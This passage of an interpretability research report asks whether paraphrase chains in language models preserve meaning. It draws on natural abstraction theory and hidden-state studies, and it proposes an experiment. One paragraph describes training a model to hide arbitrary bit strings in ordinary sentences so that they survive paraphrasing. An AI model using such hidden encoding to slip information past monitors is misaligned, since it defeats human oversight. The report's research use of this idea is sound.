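The theorem is part of Wentworth's work on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world can be summarized briefly by leaving out most details, and that many different minds and machines learn to use the same summaries. Lang and colleagues illustrate it with a rotating gear. The gear's rotation speed can be estimated from any patch of its metal and affects things some distance away, while the jiggling of a single atom has no predictable effect on anything far off. Any system that needs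 to predict the gear's effects should therefore track its speed and ignore the atom.

If the hypothesis is true of language, wording might be like the atom and meaning like the speed of rotation. But the theorem alone gives little support for this. Lang and colleagues point out in an appendix, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, that the theorem sets no limit on the size of the surviving summary. It still holds if every player repeats the message perfectly, in which case the "summary" is the whole message.

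They also object that the theorem describes an infinite limit, whereas useful abstractions work at finite distances. The gear's rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out its effects long before they reach another galaxy. Another objection is that two systems can hold the same information in forms so different that neither can use the other's. An encrypted file contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can't use it.

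Wentworth agreed with the objections about finite distances and form, and conceded that an earlier statement about small summaries had been too strong. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) later gave conditions under which two Bayesian agents that make the same predictions can translate between their internal variables. Other critics dispute the hypothesis itself, for example in *Abstractions are not Natural*.

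### What survives in a paraphrase chain

Applying Wentworth's theorem to paraphrase chains is new to this report, but the theorem's main assumption fits them well. A model in such a chain sees only the latest text, unlike a person who mishears a message and can ask for it again.

With greedy decoding, once a chain reaches a fixed point, the only information left about its starting text is which basin it was in. Any differences between starting texts in the same basin are lost.

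A two-cycle also preserves which of its two sentences a chain started from. Qwen's greedy chain from "We begin with a prologue." returns to that sentence in every even-numbered round. A chain from "We start with a prologue." would reach "We begin with a prologue." in every odd-numbered round. The two chains share a basin but never reach the same sentence in the same round. Someone who saw only round 1,000 could therefore tell which of the two sentences the chain had started from, provided the decoding was exactly deterministic. This information lasts forever but has nothing to do with meaning, because the two sentences mean the same thing.

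As a larger example, suppose there are eight equally likely starting texts, so identifying one takes three bits. Four lead to one two-cycle and four to another, and in each group two chains run one round behind the other two. Once the chains have settled, one bit identifies the cycle, another identifies the step, and the third is lost. At most one of the two surviving bits can concern meaning.

Sampling changes the result. If every text can eventually lead to every other, and the chain does not alternate strictly, its long-run distribution is the same wherever it starts. The information about the starting text then falls to zero, so content disappears as surely as wording does, only later. (If a top-p cutoff creates separate recurrent classes, the chain also preserves which class it entered.)

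How much later depends on the error rate. Suppose a text reports that a medical trial succeeded, and each rewrite has a chance ε of reversing the result, in either direction. The chance that the text still gives the original result after n rounds is

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^n.

If each round has a one in a thousand chance (ε) of reversing the result, the chance that the text still states the original result is 95% after 50 rounds, 68% after 500 and practically 50% after 5,000. If the model also switches between two synonyms with a probability of 20% per round, the chance of finding the original synonym falls to about 50% after only ten rounds. Between roughly 10 and 100 rounds, the text therefore usually keeps the original result even though its wording no longer shows which synonym the original used.

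Lang and colleagues suggest looking for abstractions on plateaus of this kind, where the amount of information stays nearly constant for a while. For sampled chains, the argument that what survives is the model's notion of meaning has to be about such a plateau, because there may be nothing left to interpret in the limit.

Long survival doesn't show that a feature is part of the meaning either. Suppose the model switches between the two synonyms with a probability of 99.9% in each round instead of 20%. It then fails to switch as rarely as it reverses the trial's result, so we can recover whether the original synonym falls in odd or even rounds for just as long as we can recover the result. The sampled Qwen chain that Geng and colleagues print alternates between "begin" and "start" almost this regularly.

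### The instruction and the measure of similarity

What survives also depends on the prompt. In Song and colleagues' word task, the letter sum survived because the prompt required it, though it is clearly not the model's notion of meaning. A paraphrasing prompt likewise requires the model to keep the meaning, so meaning survives partly because of the prompt. Perez and colleagues' comparison of rephrasing with looser tasks suggests that the instruction matters a great deal.

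A model can reliably reword a sentence without changing its meaning only if something in its processing distinguishes changes of meaning from changes of wording. But much of the content can survive without this ability. In "Sue now has two children and is expecting a third.", the name and the numbers will survive if the model copies them, which it could do even in a language it did not know. Content that the model has to express in new words is better evidence that it makes the distinction.

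Most measurements of meaning in these experiments also depend on a second model. Wang and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence-embedding model, to compare paraphrases with the original text. A high similarity shows that MiniLM places the two texts close together, but not that GPT-4o-mini treats them as equivalent. Tacheny states this limit explicitly and does not claim that the embedding space is the true state space of the model that writes the texts.

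An embedding can also miss a small change in wording that greatly changes the meaning. "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" and "Evelyn sold Eleanor the cake" contain the same words, so a measure that depends mainly on vocabulary will rate them as nearly identical. The same can happen when someone inserts "not" into a long paragraph.

Calibrating the scores against human ratings doesn't solve this, because it keeps pairs in the same order. If a faithful paraphrase has a cosine of 0.90 with the original and a near-copy that reverses the facts has a cosine of 0.95, any cutoff that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the near-copy. A set of near-copies with one fact changed would be a more informative baseline. The chain's later texts should be closer to the original than these near-copies are. An embedding model that doesn't score known faithful paraphrases above such near-copies is unsuitable for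 this comparison.

### Whether outputs reflect internal states

Even a perfect measure of meaning would describe only the model's outputs. To learn how the model represents meaning, researchers have to look at its hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next.

Outputs can be a poor guide to these states. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B counted repeated tokens under five wordings of the same instruction, where the right answer was 10. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which token ranks highest at that layer.

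| Wording of the instruction | Number favoured on entering layer 26 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 10 |
| "List first" and "simple" | 8 | 8 |

With the original wording, the right number was present at layer 26 but the answer was wrong. The "how many" and "tally" versions gave the same answer from different intermediate numbers. These results come from one task with one small model, but they show that agreement between outputs does not guarantee agreement inside the model, or vice versa.

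*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes an extreme case in which someone could train a small model to encode arbitrary bit strings as ordinary sentences, so that the bits could be recovered even after the sentences were paraphrased. If this model translated another model's internal activity into sentences and back, the encoded information would survive paraphrasing, but the sentences' apparent meaning would probably have nothing to do with what the other model was computing.

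### Evidence that hidden states agree across wordings

The direct evidence is more encouraging. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that a model maps inputs with the same meaning to nearby points in its middle layers, even when they are in different languages. They gave four models 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations, and compared the hidden states at the last token. The states for a sentence and its translation were more similar than those for non-matching sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

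Non-matching sentences are an easy baseline, because two random sentences usually differ in topic as well as in detail. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test with English sentences and formal descriptions of who did what. They swapped two names in the description, so that "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" was paired with a description in which Evelyn was the seller. Both descriptions used the same words, but across 2,233 sentences the hidden states for the sentence were generally more similar to those for the correct description. BLOOM, the oldest design among the models, did little better than chance.

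They also compared arithmetic expressions. The hidden states for "5+3" were more similar to those for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value. For addition, this evidence is weaker than it appears, because two-number sums with the same value also have the same average. A model that only averaged the numbers in each expression would show part of the effect.

To test whether the model uses these similar states, Wu and colleagues also altered them. In expressions such as "4=1+3", they added a vector derived from English number words to make the model write 2 instead of 3. With a strong enough change, the model wrote "4=1+2+1" or its equivalent in more than 90% of 846 expressions. The extra term compensates for the altered number, which suggests that later layers used the state as a quantity.

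Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, tested paraphrases within one language. They built 1,400 groups of sentences, each with an original, 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning. For "What is the official language of France?", one paraphrase was "Which language holds official status in France?" and one sentence with a different meaning was "What is the national currency of France?" The currency question shares five of its seven words with the original and the paraphrase shares three, so comparing the wording alone would favour the currency question.

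For each group, Dasgupta and colleagues looked for directions in the hidden states that varied a lot when the meaning changed and little when only the wording did. Formally, they compared the two kinds of variation along a direction v by the ratio

λ(v) = (variation when the meaning changes) / (variation when the wording changes)

and kept the directions with the highest ratios. They then took the part of a hidden state along these directions from one sentence, put it into another, and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's predictions for the next token changed.

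| Source of the replacement | Change in predictions, range over nine models |
|---|---|
| A paraphrase of the sentence | 0.034–0.052 |
| A sentence from the same group with a different meaning | 0.337–0.427 |
| A sentence from another group | 0.974–0.986 |

For every model, replacing the state with one from a changed sentence had at least eight times the effect of replacing it with one from a paraphrase. The researchers found the directions with half of each group's sentences and ran the test on the other half.

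The result shows that part of the hidden state is stable across paraphrases and affects the output. It does not show that the whole state is stable, since the method selects the directions that best separate meaning from wording. When Dasgupta and colleagues swapped the rest of the state, predictions changed by similar amounts for paraphrases and for sentences with a different meaning, so the rest seems to mix meaning and wording. The sentences were also synthetic, and each group had its own set of directions. The experiment therefore supports the view that meaning and wording are separable around each sentence, but not that one set of "meaning directions" works for all language.

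It may be too much to expect a model to separate meaning completely from wording. *Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* (2025) used model embeddings to predict activity in the brain's language areas. The average embedding of many paraphrases sometimes predicted the activity as well as, or better than, the embedding of the sentence people had read. But part of the activity depended on the exact wording. If human language areas respond to both meaning and wording, a model that does the same does not necessarily lack a notion of meaning.

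### A test that compares basins with hidden states

None of these experiments on hidden states followed paraphrase chains. To test whether basins correspond to what a model represents, a researcher would have to start chains from several wordings of the same content and from near-copies with a changed fact, then check whether the chains that merge are those whose starting texts have similar hidden states.

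The near-copies need to be chosen carefully, as the cake sentence shows. "Evelyn bought the cake from Eleanor" means nearly the same as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", but has a different verb and word order. "Evelyn sold Eleanor the cake" looks much more like the original but swaps the buyer and seller. If basins follow meaning, the first two sentences should end in the same basin and the third in a different one. Changing a name or a number would make a weaker test, because the model could keep the two versions apart by copying.

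People should write the paraphrases, because a model's paraphrases might already contain its preferred wording and merge for that reason. One hundred original sentences, with five paraphrases and five near-copies of each, would give 1,100 chains. Running each for 50 rounds would take 55,000 rewrites, which is manageable with a small open model. Greedy decoding, with software that always gives the same output for the same input, would make the endpoints well defined. The researcher would need to compare whole cycles, since two chains on the same cycle may be at different points in it.

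| Accurate paraphrases | Near-copies with a changed fact | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | Stay apart | Basins follow meaning |
| Merge | Merge with the original | Chains lose facts as well as wording |
| Stay apart | Stay apart | Chains preserve differences in wording |
| Stay apart | Merge with the original | Basins follow wording more than meaning |

Wang and colleagues observed that models mostly swap synonyms after the first round, which makes the third result quite likely. A chain that starts with "sold" might never change to "bought", in which case the two accurate sentences would settle on different cycles. The basins would then be too narrow to serve as classes of equivalent texts, even if the model represents both sentences the same way.

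Comparing hidden states would help separate these possibilities. If two accurate paraphrases had similar states in the middle layers but their chains stayed apart, the model would be representing the shared meaning while preserving a difference in wording. If their states differed but their chains merged, the merging would probably come from the model's usual style. Where near-copies merged with the original despite clearly different states, the model must have encoded the changed fact when first reading the text and lost it during rewriting.

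The comparison needs a way to remove the effects of wording from the hidden states. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a method for systems that describe hidden states in words, where a "listener" scores each description. It treats the score as a response to meaning plus a smaller response to form. Paraphrases leave the meaning unchanged, so they measure the response to form. If wording alone can move the score by at most 0.1 and a changed fact moves it by 0.5, then at least 0.4 comes from the change in meaning. The same calculation would work for distances between hidden states if the two effects added up, an assumption that the paper identifies as the main difficulty.

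Agreement between basins and hidden states would still be only a correlation. A stronger test would use Dasgupta and colleagues' method to replace the meaning-related part of the hidden state with another sentence's during the first rewrite, then check whether the chain ended in that sentence's basin. Repeating this with parts of the state that mainly reflect wording would show whether meaning in particular determines which basin the chain reaches.

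Parts of the test already exist. Dasgupta and colleagues have the sentence groups and the measurements of hidden states, and Geng and colleagues have the chains, though from different starting texts. Lang and colleagues proposed a similar experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which a model would repeatedly redraw each pixel based on the others. The hope is that a six would remain a six, though perhaps the way it is drawn would change. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that combines paraphrase chains from matched starting texts with measurements of hidden states. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* says it is unclear how far current models treat paraphrases alike, and urges AI companies to measure it.

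Running the test on several models would also provide evidence about the natural abstraction hypothesis. Two models could settle on different wordings every time and still sort the starting sentences into the same groups, so comparing only the final texts would miss this agreement. For each pair of starting sentences, the researcher would instead record whether the chains merged in both models, in neither or in only one. If different models agreed on most pairs, and the groups matched human judgements of meaning better than they matched similarity of wording, that would be evidence that the models preserve the same distinctions.
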